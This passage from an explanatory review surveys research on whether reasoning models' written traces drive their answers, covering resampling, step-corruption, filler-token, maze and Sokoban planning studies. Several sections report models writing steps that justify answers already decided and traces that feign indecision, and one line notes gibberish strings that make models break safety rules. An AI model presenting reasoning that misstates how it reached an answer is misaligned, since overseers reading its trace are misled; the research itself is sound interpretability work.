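Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another, which can show where in the network information passes from the trace to the answer. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applied it to three small models distilled from R1. In a controlled task, changing the activations at key tokens of the trace could flip the answer. But a patch can put the network in a state it would never reach on its own. The answer may then change through a pathway the model doesn't normally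 use, or stay the same because another pathway compensates.

A related method, from *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (Chang, 2026), leaves the text unchanged but stops the model from attending to an earlier chunk of 16 tokens, only at points where the model is uncertain how to continue. Across four small models, the most influential 5% of chunks accounted for about 23% to 28% of the total influence. The method underestimates a chunk's influence if later tokens already contain its information.

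### Which sentences matter most

Bogdan and colleagues rely mainly on resampling. For each sentence in a trace, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it. Some of the second group began with much the same sentence again, so they counted only those that began with a different one. The importance of a sentence is then

D_KL( answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it )

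D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose that when a sentence is included, 90% of continuations end in the answer 19 and 10% in 20, and that when it is removed, 40% end in 19 and 60% in 20. The divergence is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. The divergence would be 0 if the sentence made no difference.

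Both groups of continuations start from the same text and activations. If those activations already determined the answer, the model would give it whichever sentence came next. A high score is therefore good evidence that the written sentence affects the answer.

The researchers used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, which averaged 144 sentences. With resampling, sentences that set out a plan, expressed uncertainty or backtracked scored highest. Sentences that carried out calculations scored lower, although they were the most common kind. With forced answers, calculations scored highest. A likely reason is that a plan largely fixes the calculations that follow, so resampling tends to reproduce them, while a forced answer changes only once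 the calculation has been written.

These results come from conditions that favour finding important sentences. The model solved each problem on some attempts and failed on others, and the researchers left out the part of each trace where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. That part probably contains much of the repeated checking that Kang, Deng and colleagues found to be mostly confirmatory.

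A high score doesn't show that a sentence is part of a search, because text that evaluates nothing can also affect the answer. For example, making a distilled model start with "Okay" instead of "To" can change its accuracy. The trace about 66666 is better evidence, because the model compared two methods and rejected its first answer. Blocking attention to the sentence where the model decided to recheck its answer of 20 affected the later sentences that identified and explained the conflict, so the later evaluation depended on the earlier text.

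### Changing the model's own checks

*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, presented at a workshop at ICML 2026, changed the evaluations themselves. It tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Both models solved about 95% of the problems at high reasoning effort.

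The study identified six main patterns of reasoning, including systematic search, spotting an analogy, and humanlike strategic problem solving. In the strategic passages, the researchers corrected some of the models' mistaken checks of their own work and corrupted some of the correct ones. They found that these checks affected whether the final solution was correct.

This is close to the false-evaluation test proposed earlier for the 4-6-8 puzzle. Correcting mistakes strengthens the evidence, since corruption alone might only disrupt a model's reasoning. But the researchers changed checks in the strategic passages and not in those they classed as systematic search. The result shows that the models use written evaluations, which search requires, but not that they use them to choose among several options still under consideration.

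They also found part of the mechanism. The gpt-oss models are mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A small set of experts strongly affected whether the models checked their work, and combining these experts' outputs could induce checking.

### Steps with little effect

Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley reached a much less favourable result. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored each step by how much it changes the probability P of the model's eventual answer. They altered steps by making small random changes to the numbers, and measured P by making the model answer right after the step. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too:

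N = P(step intact) − P(step altered), with the earlier steps intact

S = P(step intact) − P(step altered), with the earlier steps altered

score = (|N| + |S|) / 2

N measures whether the step is necessary, and S measures whether it can support the answer without the earlier steps. Suppose altering a step lowers P from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.10 when they are not. Then N is 0.02, S is 0.50, and the score is their average, 0.26. From N alone, we would conclude that the step hardly matters, but the model relies on it when the earlier steps are not intact.

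Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, nearly 60% of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations. A few steps had large effects. On AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had a mean score of about 0.03, and only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) finds that long stretches of a trace can make no progress, while as little as 20% of a trace can help a weaker model with problems it had failed to solve.

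When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had the model answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. Removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered accuracy. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 shortened traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its output fell from 732 to 488 tokens. The paper reports this as a 66% reduction, but those figures give one third.

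Once a trace contains the solution, the model can answer from it without using the earlier plan or dead ends, even if it needed them during the search. The score also depends on an immediate answer, so a sentence that sets a new direction may have no measurable effect yet. Changing numbers does little to a sentence such as "convert it to decimal instead", which contains none. Some of the plans and reversals that Bogdan and colleagues found most important could therefore count as decorative here. The figure of 30% to 60% is best read as the share of steps that hardly affect what the model would answer at that moment.

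Zhao and colleagues found cases where a model made errors in earlier steps, then wrote a correct check, but still gave the wrong answer. This is harder to reconcile with search, because the final answer didn't reflect the correct check. When they steered the check's activations along a direction derived from the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, they recovered about 51% of the correct answers in the best case.

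### Causing an answer or justifying it

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested how gpt-oss-20b adds two three-digit numbers, a task they chose because the model might be able to do it without writing anything. They prepared 256 traces in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the trace gives 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546, and then states the sum twice.

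In one study, researchers changed one number in a model's written steps and checked whether the next result changed to match. For example, if "511 + 30" became "611 + 30", a model using the written number should continue with 641. On average, the result matched the altered number only 39.3% of the time. When the researchers altered the final sum, which the model only had to copy, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original. They conclude that when the model gave the original sum, it had determined its answer independently of the trace. But the correct addends were still in the text, so the model could have recomputed the sum from them.

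Their further tests support this alternative. The number 511 appears twice in the trace, as the result of one step and as the input to the next. Changing only the second instance produced a result that matched the change 21.1% of the time, while changing both always did. Changing only the second statement of the final sum never altered the answer given to the user, but changing both statements altered it 99.2% of the time. The model seems to rely on the written numbers when they agree and to use other information when they don't.

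Altering a number in the trace also changes how the model works. Kang, Musker and colleagues recorded the model's attention patterns on other, unaltered addition problems, then forced it to use those patterns while it read an altered "511". The share of results consistent with the altered number rose from 21.1% to 73.3%. With attention patterns recorded from altered traces, the share was 14.7%. So the model would usually have used the written number, but it shifted its attention away once the number was wrong. Experiments that corrupt numbers, including those by Zhao and colleagues, may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its trace in normal use.

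The researchers also let the model continue freely after an error, and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand:

| What the model did | Share of continuations |
|---|---|
| Openly corrected the error | 73.3% |
| Followed the error to a wrong sum | 3.3% |
| Added a step that cancelled the error | 10.0% |
| Reasoned from the error but gave the correct sum anyway | 13.3% |

They treat the last two rows as justification of an answer the model already had. The last row is good evidence for this, since in one case the written steps led to 601 and the model then stated the correct sum, 901. The row above is less clear, because the model could have corrected the error without already knowing the sum. While adding 252 and 175, it met a planted 500 and wrote 252 + 500 − 325. Subtracting 325 just turns the 500 back into the 175 from the question.

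### When a task needs the trace

Much of the disagreement makes sense if the model needs its trace for some tasks and not for others. It has little need for the trace when it can reach an answer in a single pass, but it has to write down part of any computation with too many dependent steps for one pass. A model may still use a trace it could do without, and the attention results suggest that gpt-oss-20b does this.

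*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) tested small transformers on tasks they could solve without a written trace and on one they could not. It used causal tracing, which measures how much the answer depends on the activations at each token and layer. On the tasks that models could solve without a trace, it found no clear link between particular tokens and the answer in models that did write one. The other task required two look-ups, the second of which depended on the result of the first. In models that wrote a trace for this task, the answer depended on the tokens in a clear sequence.

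The same contrast appears in much larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that often take several steps. Partway through a trace, they estimated the model's eventual answer with a probe on its activations and by making it answer immediately. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge from the text so far whether the model being studied had settled on an answer.

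They then compared how quickly the accuracy of the probe and of the reader rose over the trace. A difference near zero means the answer becomes readable in the activations at about the same rate as in the text. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. On the easier MMLU-Redux questions, the probe could usually decode the answer near the start, although the text continued as if the answer were still undecided. For gpt-oss-120b, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so a considerable gap remained even on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions.

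Comparing models of different sizes on MMLU-Redux helps separate difficulty from question type. The probe could predict the answer early in the trace of the full 671-billion-parameter R1. In a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, it started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A small model can therefore need a trace for questions that a large model can answer without one. Stopping the trace once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux but only 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

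Backtracking partly fits this pattern. Boppana and colleagues found it almost entirely in traces where the probe's estimate of the answer shifted substantially, which suggests that it accompanies real uncertainty. But their results were inconsistent on whether the backtracking and the shifts happened at the same moment.

Comparing accuracy with and without a trace gives a rougher measure of how much models need one. On 500 MATH problems, Zhang and colleagues found that the trace raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points in distilled models and about 5 in the full R1. The models without a trace were still told to reason step by step in their answers, so these figures probably understate how much writing out the steps helps. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review by Sprague and others of more than 100 papers found that traces help most when a task involves symbols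 or combines several parts. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), from Apple, found that reasoning models had an advantage on puzzles of medium complexity but not on the simplest or hardest ones.

### Varying the difficulty

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used a causal intervention on tasks of different difficulty. They took problems a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. They mainly tested Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary chat model, on school word problems (GSM8K), exam questions (MMLU) and a varied set of hard reasoning tasks (BBH).

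| Task | Accuracy before any change | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Reached a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

A language model sorted the continuations. The split between ignoring and correcting an error depended heavily on that model's instructions, but the values in the last column did not. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trend.

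The first comparison varied both the task and the type of error, because the GSM8K errors were changes to numbers or operators and the others were false statements in words. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations. False statements led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time on GSM8K, while numerical errors did so 64.5% of the time on multistep arithmetic from BBH. They attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to task difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error. But the type of error seems to matter more than that, because false statements led to wrong answers only about 19% to 24% of the time on three computational BBH tasks, including multistep arithmetic.

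A question can also be hard without requiring written reasoning. Among the exam subjects, wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, which requires knowledge more than long calculation. A model that is unsure of a fact may accept a false statement because it has no better information. The result for multistep arithmetic is better evidence that the model depends on its written calculation, since later steps use the results of earlier ones.

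In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, errors spread less often and difficulty mattered less. Jia and Mu attribute this to self-checking that reasoning models learn in training. If they are right, when a planted error leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have caught the error and found the correct branch of the search, rather than ignored the text.

A task can also need a trace without needing a search. Multiplying two long numbers requires written intermediate results, and an error in one of them will usually make the answer wrong, but the order of operations doesn't depend on those results. To show that a trace carries out a search, researchers need to change the verdict on one option and check which option the model tries next. The Tower of Hanoi study changed the verdicts but reported only whether the final solution was correct.

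## The case that traces are learned style

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has made the fullest case that traces are learned style. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers who treat traces as a record of a model's thinking are fooling themselves.

### The argument

Proponents of this view point out that training usually rewards only the answer. If a passage of nonsense happened to make correct answers more likely, training would reinforce it as readily as a sound derivation.

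More readable traces are also not always more useful. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so DeepSeek did extra training on readable English for the released R1. Kambhampati and colleagues say that this made the answers less accurate, without any measured improvement in the steps themselves. In another study from their group, small models learned most from R1's long, meandering traces, which people rated the least interpretable of those they saw.

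The group argues that traces still look like thought because models imitate human writing. R1 writes pages even on simple problems, and few readers check those pages line by line. In one of the group's experiments, people trusted an answer more when it came with a trace or a summary of one, whether or not the answer was right.

Kambhampati and colleagues use R1's "aha" as their main example. A person may say "aha" when something has just changed in their mind. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such internal state, and that the only difference after the word is one more token in its input. This claim is too strong, because the work on backtracking showed that a model's activations partly predict a reversal before the model writes "wait". Such a word can therefore mark a change that has already happened inside the network.

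The group also suggests how meaningless text could help. Let T be a problem and PA some additional text, which they call a prompt augmentation. The text is useful if

P(model solves T, given T + PA) > P(model solves T, given T alone)

A PA does not have to make sense to a person. For instance, strings of gibberish can get models to break their safety rules. On this view, which the group calls speculative, a reasoning model has learned to write a helpful PA for each problem.

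Kambhampati described to Quanta Magazine a related hypothesis he calls "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this account, a model has learned from a vast number of worked solutions, and its trace adds text to the context that makes similar solutions more likely to come next. In the 4-6-8 puzzle, writing "leaving 4 and 6" would make "4 × 6 = 24" a likely continuation because the two often appear together. The model could then finish the puzzle without comparing options.

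He also argues that describing the steps to a solution is much harder for a language model than guessing the solution. That may be true of easy problems, but the theorems about written steps suggest the opposite for problems with many dependent steps. A model may be unable to compute the answer to such a problem in a single pass, even though each written step is simple.

Kambhampati and colleagues take a narrower position than their paper's title suggests. They accept that traces may sometimes have a meaning people can read, and claim only that traces need not have one. They don't object to research into how the tokens help the model, and they exclude tool calls, which must be in a form the receiving software can process. A model could therefore carry out a real search in a notation nobody can read, and they would still be right about what readers can learn from the trace.

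### Training on the wrong traces

The group's main experiment used traces that a program could check. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path between two squares of a 30-by-30 maze. As in the Searchformer project, the training text contained the maze, then a record of the squares A-star listed and explored, then the path. The models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. They started from random weights and trained on 500,000 mazes.

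Some models trained on mazes with corridors and no loops, generated by Wilson's algorithm. Others trained on Searchformer-style mazes, where walls cover a random 30% to 50% of the squares. The researchers tested both groups of models on 1,000 mazes of each of five types. The checking program replayed every trace and rejected it at the first illegal operation, such as exploring a wall.

On new Wilson mazes, the Wilson-trained model found a legal path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths followed a valid trace, one that obeyed A-star's rules. On Searchformer-style mazes, the model trained on them found a legal path 56.2% of the time, but only 81.1% of those paths followed a valid trace, so nearly one in five came after a search that broke the rules.

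Longer searches weakened the connection further. In a separate test, a model trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, but only 16.2% of mazes where A-star needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Among its correct answers, the share with a valid trace fell from 87.9% to 51.8%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the algorithm's style but not its mechanism.

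They then paired each training maze with the trace of a different maze, keeping the correct path at the end. The table shows the percentage of test mazes for which each model found a legal path.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, paths only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
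| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Kruskal and depth-first mazes, like Wilson's, have no loops, while the drunkard's walk produces open caves. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they usually did at least as well as the others. Among the unfamiliar types, their largest lead was on the caves, where the Searchformer-style model scored 95.4% when trained on swapped traces and 62.1% when trained on correct ones. Repeating that comparison from different random starting weights gave the same ordering.

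In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy dipped when only some of the traces were swapped and recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. The researchers infer that the traces' consistency matters more than their correctness.

Reinforcement learning on correct paths directly tested the argument about rewards. On Searchformer-style mazes, it raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Traces from the Wilson-trained model stayed about as valid as before, so the reward does not always make traces less valid, though it evidently doesn't ensure that they stay valid. The model trained on swapped Wilson traces also improved, reaching 99.5% on Wilson mazes without ever writing a valid trace.

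Trace length was also an unreliable guide to a maze's difficulty. The Wilson-trained model wrote longer traces for harder Wilson mazes, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between its trace lengths and A-star's, but on Searchformer-style mazes the correlation was 0.02. On 100 trivial grids with the start and goal in open space, the model solved five and often wrote until it reached its length limit.

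### What the models might be doing instead

Valid traces and correct answers are more closely connected than these comparisons suggest. The published error counts imply that, over all five types of maze, the Wilson-trained model wrote a valid trace, meaning one that obeyed A-star's rules, before about 96% of its correct answers and at most about 16% of its wrong ones. Part of this gap arises because unfamiliar mazes make both invalid traces and wrong answers more likely. Still, a single illegal operation among hundreds makes a trace invalid, and a search with one such error can find the right path.

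The swapped-trace result is harder to dismiss, because a trace from another maze contains nothing about the maze being solved, so the model cannot have read the path from it. The extra tokens might have let the network do more computation in its activations to find the path. Alternatively, predicting A-star's operations during training might have taught the model how squares connect and how distances add up, which would help even if the trace were useless at test time. Having the swapped-trace models answer without a trace would help distinguish these explanations.

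Neither explanation shows that the models trained on correct traces ignored their traces, since two models can reach similar scores by different methods. The swapped-trace models' lead on unfamiliar mazes may suggest that the other models depended on their traces. Across the five maze types, 31% to 36% of the traces from models trained on correct ones contained malformed text, compared with 4% to 10% for the swapped-trace models. Malformed text would lower the scores of a model that uses its trace but have little effect on one that has learned to disregard it.

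Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with A-star's steps written as English sentences. This setup is closer to how developers make real reasoning models.

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Paths only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
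| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The researchers consider these results largely consistent with their main ones, since training on swapped traces was far better than no training. But training on paths alone did as well or better on four of the five types, so the swapped traces seem to have added almost nothing. The content of the traces did matter in this pretrained model, since correct traces gave the best score on four types and led by 21 points on depth-first mazes.

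Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Kambhampati's group fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions that break down into checkable parts. Training on incorrect intermediate steps with correct final answers gave better results than training on correct steps. The earlier finding that the structure of demonstrations matters more than their content also suggests that pretrained models can tolerate wrong steps. These findings concern what models need during training, however, and large trained models often change their answers when researchers alter the traces.

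In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects more generally to drawing conclusions about reasoning models from toy ones. He criticizes another study from Arizona State, which trained a model of about 600,000 parameters to transform strings of letters. He argues that such a model is too small, that reasoning needs natural language, and that following a fixed rule involves no choice between options. He adds that people also rely on templates and do badly outside their own fields, so such failures don't show that a model's reasoning is fake.

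The objection about choice does not apply to the mazes, because A-star has to choose which square to explore next. The objections about size and language are stronger. In *Beyond Semantics*, correct traces did best only in the one test that used a larger model and English traces.

### Meaningless tokens

Text with no content can raise accuracy. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) replaced the chain of thought with a row of dots, known as filler tokens. Their main task is to determine whether a list of digit strings contains three that add up to zero in every position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first position and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second.

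A model with 34 million parameters scored 100% on lists of 12 strings with dots and 66%, close to chance, without them. It did not need the dots on lists of six. On a simpler task that involved matching pairs, it scored 93.6% with dots, 95.1% with a written chain of thought and 78.7% with neither.

The model needed special training to benefit from the dots. Half of its training examples contained dots, and the other half wrote out the sum of every pair of strings. Each sum depends only on the input, so the network can compute different pairs at different dots in parallel, then check for a third string that completes one. Training on dots alone left accuracy at about 71% on lists of 14, no better than without dots. Pfau and colleagues also tried written chains in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones. In eight of nine runs, what the models learned from these chains did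 not transfer to the dots.

Unlike a written step, a filler token such as a dot adds no result to the text, so the network's depth still limits what the model can compute. Pfau and colleagues show that a transformer with a polynomial number of filler tokens stays within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve.

Dots can therefore replace written reasoning when the model can check all pairs at once, or when a search is shallow enough to fit within the network's layers. They cannot replace it in a long search where each step depends on the result of the last, so the filler result is not evidence that the text in such a trace is unnecessary.

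In 2024, large commercial models did not benefit from filler tokens, but some newer models do. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two very large open-weight models with no special training to use filler. On questions such as "the age at which Mozart died plus 93", filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gain was much smaller on some other tasks.

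Brauer and colleagues also read some of the hidden work by converting the activations at each dot into probabilities for words and numbers. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not.

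The activations at the dots affected the answer. When the researchers used 100 dots and copied these activations from one question into another that differed only in the fact to be retrieved, the model gave the first question's answer 13% of the time, and that answer generally became much more likely. So tokens that mean nothing to a reader can carry part of a computation, and a trace that can't be interpreted may still contribute to the answer.

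When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for solving an equation, each intermediate value appeared in the activations right before the model wrote it. When it wrote dots instead, the values appeared in the same order of layers as when it answered immediately, but spread over more positions. On this task, the written steps appear to match the order in which the model worked out the values, which is evidence against treating them as mere style.

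### Failure on puzzles

If models depend on approximate retrieval, they should fail on problems too far from their training examples. The best-known evidence of such failures is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested several reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that the researchers could make gradually larger. The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, swapping rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and River Crossing. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own is there too.

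Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. Around that size, the models began to write shorter traces, although most had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle hardly helped.

The researchers also checked the solutions that Claude proposed within its traces. On small puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then went on to propose wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, wrong solutions tended to come first and correct ones later, as one would expect from a working search. On the largest puzzles, it proposed no correct solutions.

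Critics objected to the Tower of Hanoi test because models had to list every move. A tower of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 disks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked models for a program that prints the solution, and they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. This was only a preliminary test, and a model may have memorized the standard program. The comment's stronger argument is that each move follows from a simple rule, so a long solution can require very little problem solving. A model that fails to carry out thousands of such moves has failed at execution, which is little evidence about its ability to search.

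*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), another critique, points out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Apple's researchers have since dropped River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and towers of more than 12 disks, but they maintain that the remaining results stand. With 8 disks, which need 255 moves, the first error typically came around move 40, long before the models could have run out of space. R1 still collapsed when the researchers removed the randomness from its choice of tokens.

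Even without random sampling, a model that always picks its most likely token can make small errors that add up. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would complete 8 disks 77% of the time, 10 disks 36%, and 12 disks less than 2%. But accumulated errors can't fully explain the failures. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12, whereas with a constant error rate the first mistake would tend to come equally late in both.

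River Crossing with three pairs is better evidence of a problem with planning. It takes only 11 moves, yet the models mostly failed, while Claude almost always completed the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi. Apple's researchers suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare online, so the models may have seen few examples. That fits approximate retrieval well, because familiarity predicted success better than length did. But River Crossing also has stricter rules and more options at each step, which would trouble a model that searches but loses track of who is on which bank.

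These models are now old, and Sébastien Bubeck says that GPT-5.5 and later models no longer have the problem. He works for OpenAI, which makes those models, and he presented no measurements. No independent retest seems to have been published.

Even if newer models solve the same puzzles, as Bubeck predicts, that would not settle how they do it. Kambhampati also expects higher scores, because he thinks the limit that Apple found, which he calls an "inference horizon", will move as companies train on more examples with better rewards. A more useful retest would add puzzles with unfamiliar rules and short solutions, and vary how many dead ends a solver meets before finding the answer.

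### Success on hard problems

The opposite argument is based on what reasoning models can now do, such as reach gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, the open geometry problem mentioned earlier. According to Bubeck, it relied on its own chain of thought, without the proof checker Lean. Since nobody had solved the problem before, the model could not have recalled a finished solution.

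Other successes depend partly on software outside the model. Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell both point out that ordinary programs often guide strong models and check their output. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, uses Lean. The whole system may well search by generating attempts and rejecting those that fail, even if no single trace does.

Models can also score well by methods the test was not meant to reward. In a study by Mitchell and others at the Santa Fe Institute, reasoning models did very well on a carefully designed set of visual puzzles by using "surface-level shortcuts". Shortcuts are harder to use on an open mathematical problem, because they still have to produce a valid proof. But a valid proof doesn't show how the model found it, and OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the trace for the unit distance problem.

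Kambhampati's explanation is that a model can combine familiar pieces into something new. Code and mathematics suit this especially well because automatic checks provide clear rewards. The hypothesis is hard to test in this form, since almost any success could be attributed to skilful combination and almost any failure to a lack of similar examples. It is also compatible with search. A person looking for a proof recalls techniques from similar problems, tries them and drops those that don't work. A model that retrieves several pieces and uses its evaluation of each to decide which to keep is searching among them.

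A model that corrects its mistakes can get the same score as one that never looks back, so the score alone can't show which process a model used. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and one uncorrected bad step ruins it. A model that picks a good step 99% of the time and never looks back succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Another model picks a good step only 90% of the time, but it notices every bad one and can retry each step once. Its chance of ending up with a good step is 1 − 0.1², which is also 99%, so it succeeds just as often.

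The first model has learned to produce very accurate steps and does no search. The second makes more mistakes and solves problems by testing steps and rejecting bad ones. If researchers removed the second try, the first model would still succeed 61% of the time, but the second model's success rate would drop to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

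## Planning in the network's activations

A trace can't show whether a model plans if the planning happens outside the trace. Some networks write no text but still have to prepare many moves ahead, so researchers can study planning in them without first working out what the words of a trace mean.

Studies of planning in activations need two kinds of evidence. The first is that a future action is decodable, meaning that a simple program called a probe can predict it from the activations. The second is that the network uses this information, which researchers test by changing the activations and seeing whether the action changes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but continuing the series takes no planning.

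### A network that plays Sokoban

The clearest case is a network that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle also used in the Searchformer project. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained it following a 2019 design by Arthur Guez and others. The network has only 1.29 million parameters. It is recurrent, meaning it carries numbers over from one move to the next, and it runs its three layers three times before each move. It learned by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, without solutions or a search program. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step.

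The researchers trained a probe to read, for each square, the direction in which the player would next push a box from there. It predicted at least 90% of these pushes 50 steps before they happened. When they edited the activations to change the probe's reading to another direction, the network made the new push about 49% of the time. The figure was 82.5% when they counted a success if any of the three other directions worked. The edits seemed to fail mainly where the new push would have trapped a box.

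A second probe read the player's own future moves fairly well, but editing the activations in the same way changed the next move only 7% of the time. So even in this network, some of the information a probe can read has little effect on the network's behavior.

When the researchers showed the network the first position six more times before letting it move, its success rate rose by 4.7%. In the levels that it could solve only with this extra time, the network otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. During the extra steps, the plan that the researchers decoded with the probe grew longer and matched the network's later moves more closely.

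The trained network also sometimes gives itself more time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. Most of these loops begin in the first five steps of a level, and giving the network six extra thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early ones. The plan was worse than usual when a loop began and improved faster than usual during it. When the researchers retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it stood still instead of making many of the loops. The delay has a measurable use in this case, even though walking in circles looks as pointless as a string of "waits" in a trace.

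### How the network extends and drops a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of how the network builds its plan in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, which line up with the squares of the level. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, the numbers represent future moves. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that the player will push a box right from that square. Clearing these channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Setting the numbers for box and player moves by hand produced the intended move 88% of the time.

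The network builds a plan in these channels as follows:

1. It raises the numbers on a few squares next to each box and each target, so that paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
2. Weights that the researchers call plan-extension kernels copy a high number to the next square in the same direction. Weaker ones copy it into the channel for another direction, so a path tends to run straight until something blocks it.
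3. Walls, boxes and targets add negative numbers, which stop the path from running past them.
4. If a path hits a dead end, the same kernels carry the negative number back along it and erase it square by square.
5. Where two directions compete at one square, each lowers the other's number until only the stronger one is left.

The last step can turn a small lead into a clear choice. Suppose "right" starts at 0.6 and "down" at 0.5, and in each round each loses half of the other's value. After one round they are 0.35 and 0.20, and after two they are 0.25 and 0.025. In the third round, "down" falls below zero and drops out. The real network also reinforces the winner, so its value stays high.

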